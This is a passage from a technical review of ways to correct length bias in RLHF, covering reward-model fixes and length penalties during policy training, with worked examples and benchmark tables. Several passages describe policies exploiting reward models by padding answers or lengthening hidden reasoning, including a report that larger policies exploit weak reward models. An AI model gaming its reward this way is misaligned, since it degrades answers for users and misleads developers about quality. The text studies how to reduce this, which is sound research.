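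A reward model may need correcting for more than length, because its choices can depend surprisingly little on the prompt. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, trained six reward models on conversations with an assistant, then tested them with each prompt swapped for an unrelated one. The reward models still preferred the same answer in at least 85% of pairs. One based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agreed with human choices 63.0% of the time with the real prompts and 60.6% with the wrong ones, while one based on Llama-3.1-8B did better with the wrong prompts.

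People had chosen the longer answer in 59.8% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer one would have done about as well as most of these reward models. Grammar and tone can also be judged without seeing the question, so length may not explain all of the result. But a reward model that barely uses the question can't determine whether the question needs one sentence or two pages, even after its preference for length is removed.

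### Changing the training data

Singhal and colleagues balanced their data by discarding pairs, which lowered accuracy. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) added pairs instead. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways.

Content-fixed rewrites change the length but keep the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler. Length-fixed rewrites change the content, for example by removing a detail or substituting different information, while keeping the length roughly constant. A classifier then checked whether each rewrite had kept or changed the meaning as intended.

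Each length-fixed rewrite is paired directly with its original for training, with the original as the winner and the degraded rewrite as the loser. For the 31-word answer about tiles, the loser might replace the warning about poisonous gas with a remark about how nice clean tiles look. Both answers have 31 words, so the reward model can only learn the preference from their content. A length penalty can't provide this signal because it would be the same for both answers.

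Kim and colleagues score the original answers and their content-fixed rewrites with a reference reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, instead of using the dataset's labels. Suppose the reference model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to the length of B, giving A′. If the reference model scores B above A′, the researchers conclude that A scored higher because of its length, and they add B and A′ to the training data as a pair with B as the preferred answer. They count the original pair as length-biased if more than half of its rewrites reverse the ranking.

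By this test, 47.4% of the pairs were length-biased. That figure is hard to interpret, because a reward model that chose at random between answers of equal length would also reverse about half of its preferences. The new labels have the same weakness, since they are correct only if the reference model can identify the better of two equally long answers, and a small reward model may not be good at that.

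The resulting 412,286 pairs removed the preference for length. Kim and colleagues tested reward models on Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. An existing reward model agreed with the voters 24.9% of the time before fine-tuning on the new pairs and 49.3% afterward. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute, left agreement at 24.8%.

But 49.3% is no better than chance. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, a reward model chooses between two answers, so guessing gets 50%. The average score rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%, and the score on chat questions fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. The reward model no longer chose answers by length, but it had not become noticeably better at judging their content.

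The corrected reward model scored near chance on benchmarks, but the policy trained on it improved. With PPO, the original reward model produced a policy that beat Llama-2-7B-Chat in 28.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons. The policy trained on the corrected one won 32.6%, with answers 45% shorter. Since AlpacaEval's judge tends to favour longer answers, a higher win rate with much shorter ones is good evidence of improvement. It is less clear why the corrected reward model helped. Training on the degraded rewrites may have helped it detect vague or damaged text, which is common in a small policy's output but rare in benchmark answers.

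### Separating length from quality

A developer can also train a reward model to score length and quality separately, then discard the length score. Shen and colleagues made an early attempt in *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023). They trained a main reward model alongside a second one that captured only length bias, then used only the main one for reinforcement learning, according to *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025).

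*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this within a single network. An ordinary reward model ends in one small layer, or head, that outputs a score. ODIN has two heads, one for quality, $r^Q$, and one for length, $r^L$. Their sum has to predict the raters' choices through the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r^Q_c + r^L_c - r^Q_r - r^L_r\big)$$

where $c$ marks the chosen answer and $r$ the rejected one. A second loss pushes the heads apart:

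$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with answer length $L$ over a batch of training examples. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head is uncorrelated with length and the length head is perfectly correlated with it. The policy then trains on $r^Q$ alone.

Suppose the 88-word answer about tiles gets 1.5 from the quality head and 2.0 from the length head, and the 31-word answer gets 2.3 and 0.7. The longer answer has the higher total, 3.5 to 3.0, which matches what a rater who likes long answers might choose. When the length head is removed, the shorter answer scores higher, 2.3 to 1.5.

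To test ODIN, the researchers trained many policies with different settings and compared the best win rates at each average answer length, so that a method wouldn't look better just because its answers were longer. ODIN did better than an ordinary reward model with both PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. Subtracting a length penalty from the ordinary reward model's scores also helped, but not as much.

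Later tests of ODIN disagree. Bu and colleagues found that ODIN and one other correction lowered agreement with human choices. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, ODIN halved the length of the policy's answers but cut their win rate from 28.5% to 11.3%. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that it hardly changed the reward model's accuracy on human comparisons. The three groups used different base models and data, so the strength of the correction may have varied. They were also comparing ODIN with their own methods, which they may have tuned more carefully.

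Part of the problem may be how ODIN measures the link between reward and length. It computes the correlation $\rho$ across a batch of answers to many prompts, while the policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. The correlation also captures only linear relationships. If a reward model adds 0, 1 and 0 points to answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens, the bonus has no correlation with length, but a policy would still earn more reward by aiming for 100 tokens.

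Zhao and colleagues designed FiMi-RM to capture such curves. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it become biased. A second, very small network then learns to predict the reward model's score from the answer's length alone, so it can learn only the average score at each length. The reward model then resumes training on human preferences, with an added loss that penalises any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps each, because the curve changes as the reward model does.

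With a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, the curve rose in nearly a straight line up to 100 tokens, more slowly up to 200, and had no clear trend after that. A fixed penalty per token large enough to cancel the bias among short answers would therefore penalize long ones far too much.

The researchers tested the reward models on held-out human comparisons:

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
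|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.8% | 80.1% | 58.7% |
| ODIN | 70.3% | 78.7% | 60.0% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.0% | 71.2% | 67.4% |

FiMi-RM is almost equally accurate whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer. It loses 1.8 points of accuracy overall because people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs, so a bias towards length raises a model's score on this test.

Zhao and colleagues then used each reward model to choose the best of eight answers. The uncorrected model's choices averaged 170 tokens and had a length-controlled win rate of 70.3% against the starting policy. FiMi-RM's choices averaged 146 tokens with a win rate of 72.8%, and ODIN's averaged 123 tokens with a win rate of 71.6%. ODIN shortened answers the most, although it had barely changed accuracy on the fixed test set. FiMi-RM's advantage in win rate is small, and the results were nearly tied when the researchers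 used the reward models to label data for DPO on a smaller Qwen model.

They also question their own target of no relationship between reward and length, because people may prefer some longer answers for good reasons.

### Taking the question into account

ODIN discards the length head for every question. Bu and colleagues keep it and let the question decide how much it counts. Their reward model adds a third head, which reads only the prompt and outputs a weight $w(x)$:

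$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r^L(x,y)$$

A request for a full explanation might get a large weight, and the question about tiles might get a weight near zero. The researchers train all three heads together on human preferences, using a loss like ODIN's to keep length and quality separate.

On WebGPT, this reward model matched human choices 63.2% of the time, slightly more often than the uncorrected one and five percentage points more often than ODIN. After PPO, the policy's answers averaged 228 tokens, down from 261 with the uncorrected reward model. GPT-4o preferred the shorter answers 37% of the time and the longer ones 28%. ODIN's policy, by contrast, narrowly lost a similar comparison.

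Bu and colleagues also tested whether the weights were sensible. They lengthened the chosen answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. A large change means that the score depends heavily on length. Across four online forums, the size of the change followed the link between length and human ratings more closely for their model than for ODIN or the uncorrected model.

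This correction succeeds only if the human ratings are a good guide. The weights are learned from the same raters whose preference for length caused the problem. If raters prefer padded answers to questions about cleaning, the prompt head will learn that cleaning questions deserve long answers. It can correct a reward model that applies one preference to every question, but not a mistake that raters make consistently about one kind of question. In early experiments, the researchers also found that answers grew longer with only some combinations of model and data, so the benefit may not carry over to other settings.

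Cai and colleagues instead get the information about length from the user. They add length instructions, such as a limit of 150 words, to ordinary preference data. They then train a modified "response-conditioned" Bradley-Terry model to distinguish what an answer conveys from whether its length meets the instruction. They report that this reduced length bias and improved adherence to length instructions, both in reward models and in a version of DPO.

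A corrected reward model should still take length into account when it matters to the user. If a user asks for at most 150 words, a 300-word answer is worse than a 140-word one, and a reward model with no sensitivity to length can't penalise the longer answer for exceeding the limit. But most people who ask about mould don't give a word limit, and for them the reward model still has to estimate how much detail is enough.

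### Calibrating the scores

All of these methods require training a reward model. Huang and colleagues correct the scores of an existing one. They treat each score as the answer's underlying quality plus a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(L)$$

The estimate of $b$ assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. Under that assumption, any trend in the average score as answers get longer is bias and can be subtracted.

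They estimate the trend with locally weighted regression, which fits a separate straight line around each answer and so can follow a curve. For each answer, the method takes a set share of the other answers, those closest in length, and weights each one by

$$\left(1 - \left(\frac{d}{D}\right)^3\right)^3$$

where $d$ is the difference in length and $D$ is the largest such difference in the group. Answers of nearly the same length count almost fully, and the most distant one counts for nothing. The fitted line gives the expected score at that length, which the method subtracts from the actual score.

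Take five answers of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 words, with scores of 1.0, 2.4, 1.8, 3.0 and 3.2, and use all five for every fit. For the 60-word answer, the largest difference is 40 words. The 40-word and 80-word answers are each 20 words away, so each has a weight of $(1 - 0.5^3)^3 = 0.67$. The answers at either end have a weight of zero. Because the remaining answers lie symmetrically around 60 words, the fitted line passes through their weighted average there:

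$$\frac{0.67 \times 2.4 + 1.8 + 0.67 \times 3.0}{0.67 + 1 + 0.67} = 2.32$$

The 60-word answer scored 1.8, so its calibrated score is 1.8 − 2.32 = −0.52. The other fits work the same way, except that their lines slope across an uneven group:

| Length | Original score | Expected score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 1.0 | 1.27 | −0.27 |
| 40 words | 2.4 | 1.79 | 0.61 |
| 60 words | 1.8 | 2.32 | −0.52 |
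| 80 words | 3.0 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| 100 words | 3.2 | 3.25 | −0.05 |

Calibration moves the highest score from the 100-word answer to the 40-word answer. This example leaves out a step in which Huang and colleagues repeat the fit three times, giving less weight to answers whose scores lie far from the line.

If the five answers were equally good on average at every length, the new ranking would be more accurate. But if the two longest scored well because only they included the warning about gas, the calibration would do the same arithmetic and move an answer without the warning to the top.

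Calibration is quick and needs no human labels. Huang and colleagues calibrated about 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor. Across 33 reward models, the regression raised the average RewardBench score by 2.93 points. The gain was 3.11 points when they subtracted a small length penalty before the regression, and 2.18 points with the penalty alone. A few reward models got worse, by about a point at most.

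Some of that gain comes from the benchmark. Always choosing the shorter answer would score 60% on RewardBench and 90% on its hardest set of chat questions, so almost anything that makes a reward model favour shorter answers will raise its score. Of the correction strengths the researchers tried, the best subtracted 1.4 times the estimated bias, which amounts to penalising length. On Zhao and colleagues' test set, where people usually preferred the longer answer, the same change would probably have lowered accuracy.

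The results after training are more persuasive. Huang and colleagues used reward models to label answers from two policies, then trained the policies on those labels with DPO. The results below are for the FsfairX reward model. The last column averages scores on eight benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning.

| Policy and reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters | Benchmark average |
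|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Uncorrected | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| Length penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| Calibrated | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, before DPO | 47.0% | 1,521 | 63.7 |
| Uncorrected | 62.8% | 2,365 | 58.9 |
| Length penalty | 67.5% | 1,491 | 60.5 |
| Calibrated | 69.5% | 1,798 | 60.8 |

The length-controlled win rate relies on much the same assumption as the calibration, so the two may share errors. The benchmarks are a more independent check. DPO lowered the average benchmark score for both policies, but by less when the rewards were corrected, which suggests that optimizing for length had done some harm beyond making answers long.

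A plain length penalty achieved most of the improvement, but its size has to suit the reward model. Huang and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points per character for every reward model. Scores from one model, Eurus-RM-7b, ranged over hundreds of points, so the penalty had no effect on them. Another model had almost no length bias, and the penalty gave its scores a correlation of −0.30 with length. The regression adapts to both cases because it measures each model's length trend before removing it.

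However, it measures that trend across all prompts at once, so the objections to pooled correlations apply here too. Where longer answers really are better, Huang and colleagues suggest subtracting only a fraction of the estimated bias. A developer would then need to know how much of the trend is legitimate, and can't work that out from the scores alone.

### Removing a direction from the activations

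Fein and colleagues also correct an existing reward model, but they act on its internal activations. Just before computing its score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, the vector $h$. The researchers look for a direction in the space of these vectors that corresponds to verbosity.

They use the concise and verbose correct solutions from their GSM8K test. They average the vectors for the verbose solutions, subtract the average for the concise ones, and scale the result to length one:

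$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}} \rVert}$$

They call this a difference-of-means probe. To correct a score, they remove the part of $h$ that lies along $p$ and let the reward model compute its score from what remains:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\, p$$

This can correct a bias in either direction, as a short calculation shows. If the final layer computes the score as $r = w \cdot h + c$, where $w$ and $c$ are fixed, then the corrected score is

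$$r' = r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

The term $p \cdot h$ measures how verbose the answer appears in the reward model's activations, and $w \cdot p$ is the change in reward per unit of verbosity. Suppose $w \cdot p$ is −0.5, so verbosity lowers the reward, and $p \cdot h$ is 6 for a verbose solution and 2 for a concise one. The correction adds 3 points to the verbose solution and 1 to the concise one, which cancels the verbose solution's two-point disadvantage. If $w \cdot p$ were positive, the correction would subtract points.

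The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
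| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest penalty for verbosity and gained the most. The gap between its accuracy on concise and verbose solutions shrank from 25.0 points to 6.4. The larger Qwen and Llama versions of Skywork both kept their accuracy on concise solutions, but Skywork-Llama-8B gained only 2.1 points on verbose ones, which could be due to chance.

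The correction worked as intended and removed almost all of DeBERTa's length bias. But DeBERTa also lost its apparent ability and now does slightly worse than guessing on both kinds of solution, because its scores on these problems had depended on little besides length.

The method works best when a reward model represents verbosity along a single direction. To test whether a model does this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its activations to tell verbose solutions from concise ones, removed the direction the classifier had found, and trained a second classifier. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the second classifier did about as well as guessing. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it could still separate many of the solutions, so that reward model must also store information about length elsewhere.

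A direction found in school mathematics might not represent the same thing in other kinds of answer. On RewardBench 2, removing it cut DeBERTa's pooled correlation with length from 0.61 to 0.07 but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.37 to 0.44. The rise is consistent with undoing a penalty on long answers, but a developer who judged the correction by pooled correlation would have thought it had failed. In the researchers' own best-of-N comparison, projection also did better than calibration for most of the reward models.

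The correction slightly lowered general accuracy. The average score on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues conclude that the correction does not significantly degrade performance, but their statistical test only ruled out a loss of five points or more. They also report that about five points separate the top five reward models on the leaderboard, so a correction could pass this test and still drop a reward model several places.

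### What happens to useful length

These corrections differ most in how they separate useful length from bias:

| Correction | Assumption about useful length |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | A rewriter can change the length without losing anything useful |
| ODIN | Better answers are not longer on average |
| FiMi-RM, calibration | Answers are equally good on average at every length |
| Adaptive correction | Raters' preferences show which questions need longer answers |
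| Response-conditioned modelling | Length matters when the user asks for it |
| Activation projection | Useful detail does not lie along the direction for verbosity |

Calibration is the easiest to check against the three answers about tiles. Suppose the estimated bias is 0.02 points per word. The 88-word answer then loses 1.14 points relative to the 31-word one, which is reasonable because the extra 57 words are padding. But the 31-word answer also loses 0.36 points relative to the 13-word one, for 18 words of safety advice. The 31-word answer still wins if the reward model had added more than 0.36 points for that advice, but if it had added less, the correction gives the dangerous 13-word answer the highest score of the three.

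ODIN and FiMi-RM retrain the reward model instead of subtracting a fixed penalty per word. The retrained model still takes the answer's text as input, so in principle it could give full credit for a useful warning and lower the score only for padding. But its scores must not rise with length overall. If better answers tend to be longer in the training data, the model can meet that condition only by scoring some good long answers too low, and the loss doesn't determine which ones.

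The adaptive correction relaxes this condition for questions where raters like detail, but it gives length the same weight for every answer to a given question. For the question about tiles, a low weight removes the reward for padding, so the warning can raise the score only through the quality head.

Counterfactual pairs and activation projection start from specific texts, so they can treat 18 words of safety advice differently from 18 words of pleasantries, but they depend on how those texts are rewritten. If GPT-4o-mini drops the warning when it shortens an answer and the classifier misses the omission, the new pair trains the reward model to give the warning no value. Projection has a similar problem because the prompt for the verbose mathematics solutions asked for more explanation and context as well as more words, so the direction probably contains some explanation along with the padding.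 Removing it may be harmless when only the final answer matters, but a student who wants to understand the steps could lose useful explanation.

Even so, a developer can read a sample of rewrites to check whether the warnings are still there. Checking whether long and short answers are equally good on average would require measuring their true quality, and a developer who could do that would not need the correction.

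## Correcting the training of the policy

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and penalize length during training. This works with any reward, including one from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem. But a per-token penalty applies to a warning about poisonous gas as well as to "Great question!", so researchers have mostly worked on which answers to penalize and by how much.

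It also matters which text gets shorter. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and chat services often hide that reasoning. Shortening the reasoning saves computation and waiting time, but the user may still get an 88-word answer about tiles.

### A fixed price per token

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda L$$

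A reward model that favours length might score the padded 88-word answer about tiles 2.0 and the concise 31-word answer 1.5. If we count words instead of tokens for simplicity, the longer answer has 57 extra words, so the two tie when $\lambda = 0.5/57$, or about 0.0088 points per word. Training favours the concise answer only when $\lambda$ is larger than this.

A larger $\lambda$ can also make answers too short. Suppose the 13-word answer, which lacks the warning, scores 1.2. It overtakes the 31-word answer once $\lambda$ passes 0.3/18, or about 0.0167. Suppose also that a student asks for a proof. The full proof takes 600 words and scores 2.5, while a 100-word sketch scores 1.0.

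| $\lambda$ per word | 88 words | 31 words | 13 words | Full proof | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.002 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.07 | −3.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.94 | −9.50 | −1.00 |

No single value of $\lambda$ gets both comparisons right, because the proof beats the sketch only if $\lambda$ is below 0.003, while the concise answer about tiles comes out ahead only if $\lambda$ is at least 0.0088.

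*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same objection and adds that a model may stop before finishing the problem to avoid the penalty. In Singhal and colleagues' PPO experiments, a length penalty raised the reward on only one of three datasets. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, which shortened answers but had side effects.

*LEASH* (2026) describes a way to adjust $\lambda$ automatically during training, raising the penalty when outputs exceed a target length and lowering it when they are shorter. This cut average reasoning length by 60% in two small models while keeping their performance competitive. The developer still has to choose a target length instead of guessing $\lambda$.

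### Comparing answers to the same prompt

GRPO already samples several answers to each prompt, so a penalty can compare their lengths with one another. A 600-word proof then competes with other attempts at the same proof, not with advice about tiles. One common version gives each answer a bonus of

$$0.5 - \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

where $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The shortest answer gains half a point and the longest loses half a point, whether they differ by five words or by five hundred.

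Dividing by the standard deviation of the lengths causes a similar problem. When a model is confident, its answers to an easy question are nearly the same length, so a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* tested such a penalty on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On MATH500, the easier of two benchmarks, accuracy fell from 87.2% under ordinary GRPO to 76.0% or 60.5%, depending on the penalty's strength. On harder competition problems, the model kept its accuracy but still used about 10,000 tokens. When asked to rotate the complex number $7+2i$ by 90 degrees, the model wrote one line of faulty working and answered $-2i$ instead of $-2+7i$.

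GR3, the method that paper proposes, divides each length by the group's average length $\bar L$, which does not shrink towards zero as the model grows confident. It also multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it:

$$R' = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha L/\bar L}$$

With $\alpha = 0.33$, the setting for mathematics, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, an answer half that length keeps 86%, and one twice that length keeps 60%. An answer with a reward of zero gains nothing from being shorter, whereas under an additive penalty it can gain. Multiplication doesn't rule out trading quality for brevity, though. The answer half the average length still scores higher than the one twice the average length unless the longer answer's original reward is at least 43% higher.

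The researchers measured rewards briefly at the start of training, then set $\alpha$ to the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length would almost always keep a non-negative advantage.

They then used a Skywork reward model to train two Qwen3 models on chat prompts. Reasoning was turned off, so the token counts below are for answers users read. Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval both use an LLM judge, but only the AlpacaEval scores control for length. Average token counts are in brackets.

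| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| GR3 | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| GR3 | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

Training Qwen3-8B with GR3 kept its answers about as long as before and gave it a higher score on Arena-Hard-Auto than training with plain GRPO did. This is strong evidence that most of the length GRPO added was unnecessary for these scores, since a judge without length control would be more likely to favour the longer answers.

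The penalty in these chat experiments was tiny. With $\alpha = 0.00133$, an answer of average length keeps 99.87% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 99.73%. The penalty probably had such a large effect because the researchers subtracted a reference answer's score from the reward model's score and passed the difference through the logistic function. Early in training, answers that score one and two points above the reference get rewards of 0.73 and 0.88, so the length factor hardly matters. Once answers score seven or eight points above the reference, the rewards are 0.9991 and 0.9997, and the length factor can decide which answer gets the higher reward. This fits the reported pattern of answers growing longer and then shorter.

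It also means that length can override a real preference late in training. A rater would choose an answer with a one-point lead 73% of the time, whether the two answers are three and four points ahead of the reference or seven and eight. In the second case, training favors an answer of average length over a better one twice as long.

A group-relative penalty keeps favoring shorter answers, because some answer in each group is always the shortest. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes training a model for a company's internal requests, instead compares the length of each answer with that of an answer to the same prompt from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. The penalty multiplies the reward and applies to deviations of 10% to 30% from that length. This standard doesn't change as the policy's answers get shorter, but if the larger model pads its answers, the policy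 can pad its own without being penalized.

### Penalties on hidden reasoning

Most research on length penalties concerns reasoning about mathematics, logic or code. A program can check the final answer, so a penalty can apply only to correct ones. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual form:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma L & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

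If $\gamma$ is small enough that $\gamma L$ stays below 1, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, however long it is.

How strongly training favors short answers still depends on how many answers in the group are wrong. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.7 after the penalty, and two wrong ones score zero. The group average is 0.4, so training reinforces both correct answers. If all four are correct, with two scoring 0.9 and two scoring 0.7, the average is 0.8, and training discourages the two longer answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* proposes comparing lengths only among correct answers and scaling the result by the share of answers that are correct.

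Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You're Right*, found that the timing of a penalty also matters. They began with a method from the Kimi developers that adds the group-relative bonus described earlier but never lets a wrong answer gain from it, though long wrong answers still lose points. When they applied this from the start of training on logic puzzles, outputs quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable. The model was losing points for long failed attempts before it had learned to solve the puzzles.

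Their "lazy" penalty applies only under three conditions. The answer has to be correct, it has to exceed the shortest correct answer by more than a set tolerance, and recent accuracy has to be close to its best so far. For a correct answer during a stable period, the length term is

$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } L \le L_{\min} + \tau \\[4pt] 0.5 - \dfrac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

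where $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ now cover only correct answers. With a tolerance $\tau$ of 200 tokens, correct answers of 400 and 550 tokens both get 0.5, and one of 900 tokens gets −0.5. Wrong answers get zero.

Yuan and colleagues compared the lazy penalty with ordinary training on logic puzzles and in three existing setups for mathematics. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training first, then the result for the lazy penalty. Lengths cover the whole output, which is mostly reasoning.

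| Setup | Accuracy | Average tokens during training | Tokens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 79%, 93% | 1,477, 889 | 2,632, 535 |
| DeepScaleR | 47.2%, 48.0% | 2,523, 1,692 | 3,072, 1,700 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0%, 42.9% | 746, 660 | 840, 670 |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2%, 43.9% | 703, 554 | 791, 620 |

In mathematics, the penalty reduced token use with little or no loss of accuracy. Removing the tolerance on the logic puzzles made outputs shorter but less accurate, as did keeping the penalty on nearly all the time.

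The researchers warn that the method may not suit dialogue or creative writing, where it may be unclear what counts as a correct answer. The answers about tiles show what could go wrong. A checker that tests only whether the instructions remove mould would pass all three, so the 13-word answer would set the minimum length. With a tolerance of 20 words, the 31-word answer would incur no penalty and the 88-word answer would incur the full penalty. That is an improvement, but the 13-word answer would still get the same reward as the 31-word answer, which includes the warning.

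Other developers make the penalty depend on difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct answers by the share of attempts that succeed, raised to a power. With a power of one, a problem solved in one attempt out of eight carries an eighth of the full penalty, which leaves the model room to reason at length on hard problems. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) also uses the success rate, and alternates between training phases with and without the penalty. Its earlier training shows that preference training doesn't always make a model's output longer. Over two rounds of RLHF before the penalty stage, the model's average length on a coding benchmark fell from 20,515 tokens to 11,808, and its accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.1%.

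NVIDIA researchers argue in *DLER* (2025) that such refinements matter less than good optimisation. They cut off outputs that passed a limit, changed other details of the training, and reduced length by more than 70% while exceeding the accuracy of earlier methods. Results in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* suggest that this works better on easier problems. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter DLER model used 1,650 tokens where its starting model had used 3,994, and its accuracy rose from 92.1% to 93.2%. On AIME 2024, which is harder, tokens fell from 13,213 to 3,272 and accuracy fell from 52.4% to 49.5%. GR3 reached 60.1% accuracy on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens.

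Some of the savings that researchers credit to penalties may come from a short limit on total output during training. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that many experiments use such a limit, and that this alone may teach models to write less. A fair test would compare runs with and without the penalty under the same limit.

### Length control in NVIDIA's Nemotron models

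*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes length control during RLHF for a released model with 30 billion parameters. NVIDIA's reward model is a language model that reasons about two answers, then scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model compares each answer with the next one in a ring, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

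Outputs quickly grew longer during this training, mostly in the hidden reasoning, although the reward model judged only the final answers. NVIDIA does not call this reward hacking, since a model can improve its answers by reasoning for longer, but the chat prompts seldom needed so much reasoning.

The correction treats reasoning and answers separately. For each, the shortest in the group gets half a point more than the longest, with the others in between. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer each earn another half point only if the reward model's score for that response is in the top fifth of its group. A response that is shortest on both counts can therefore gain two points on one that is longest on both, which is a lot on a five-point scale. Even without the extra bonuses, it could beat a response that the reward model scored 0.9 points higher.

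NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. The figure combines reasoning and answers. Most of the growth had been in the reasoning, so much of the reduction may have been there too, where users wouldn't notice it.

Later Nemotron models kept some form of length control. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same adjustments and bonuses. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) mentions "a small amount of reasoning length penalty" during RLHF. NVIDIA also penalised the length of the reward model's reasoning, which reduced the compute needed for its judgements. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger policies exploit weak reward models more often, so NVIDIA used a larger reward model.

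### Penalties that reverse the reward model's verdict

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, identify a problem with both GR3 and the Nemotron method. Both methods adjust rewards before GRPO compares them with the group average, so adjusting one answer's reward changes the average that the others are compared with.

If four answers have rewards of 0.80, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.72, their average is 0.76, so training reinforces the first two. Giving the fourth a bonus of 0.10 for being short raises the average to 0.785. The fourth answer is now above average although it had the lowest reward before the bonus, and the second is below average although its own reward hasn't changed.

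Such reversals are common when rewards are finely graded. Weng and colleagues applied GR3 with $\alpha = 0.3$ to stored groups of answers, and it reversed 11.7% of the advantages. When they converted the same scores to pass or fail, it reversed only 0.3%. A method that works on mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, can therefore behave quite differently on chat.

Their own method, QGLAS, calculates the advantages $A_i$ from the reward alone and adds a length bonus afterwards:

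$$A_i' = A_i + \lambda_g h_i$$

The term $h_i$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is above zero only for answers that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average for such answers. The group's weight $\lambda_g$ grows when the answers with positive advantages have similar scores, so brevity counts most when their scores differ little. The adjustment never changes the sign of an advantage.

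The researchers trained two models that reason before answering and chose penalty strengths that shortened outputs by about 30%. Each score is an average over three benchmarks, which cover precise instructions, difficult requests and creative writing. The numbers in brackets are average token counts, including reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 (3,792) | 43.0 (6,571) |
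| Reward only | 32.0 (4,207) | 60.3 (7,199) |
| GR3 | 29.2 (2,824) | 55.1 (4,780) |
| Nemotron method | 29.1 (2,877) | 54.8 (4,935) |
| QGLAS | 32.3 (2,845) | 60.0 (4,904) |

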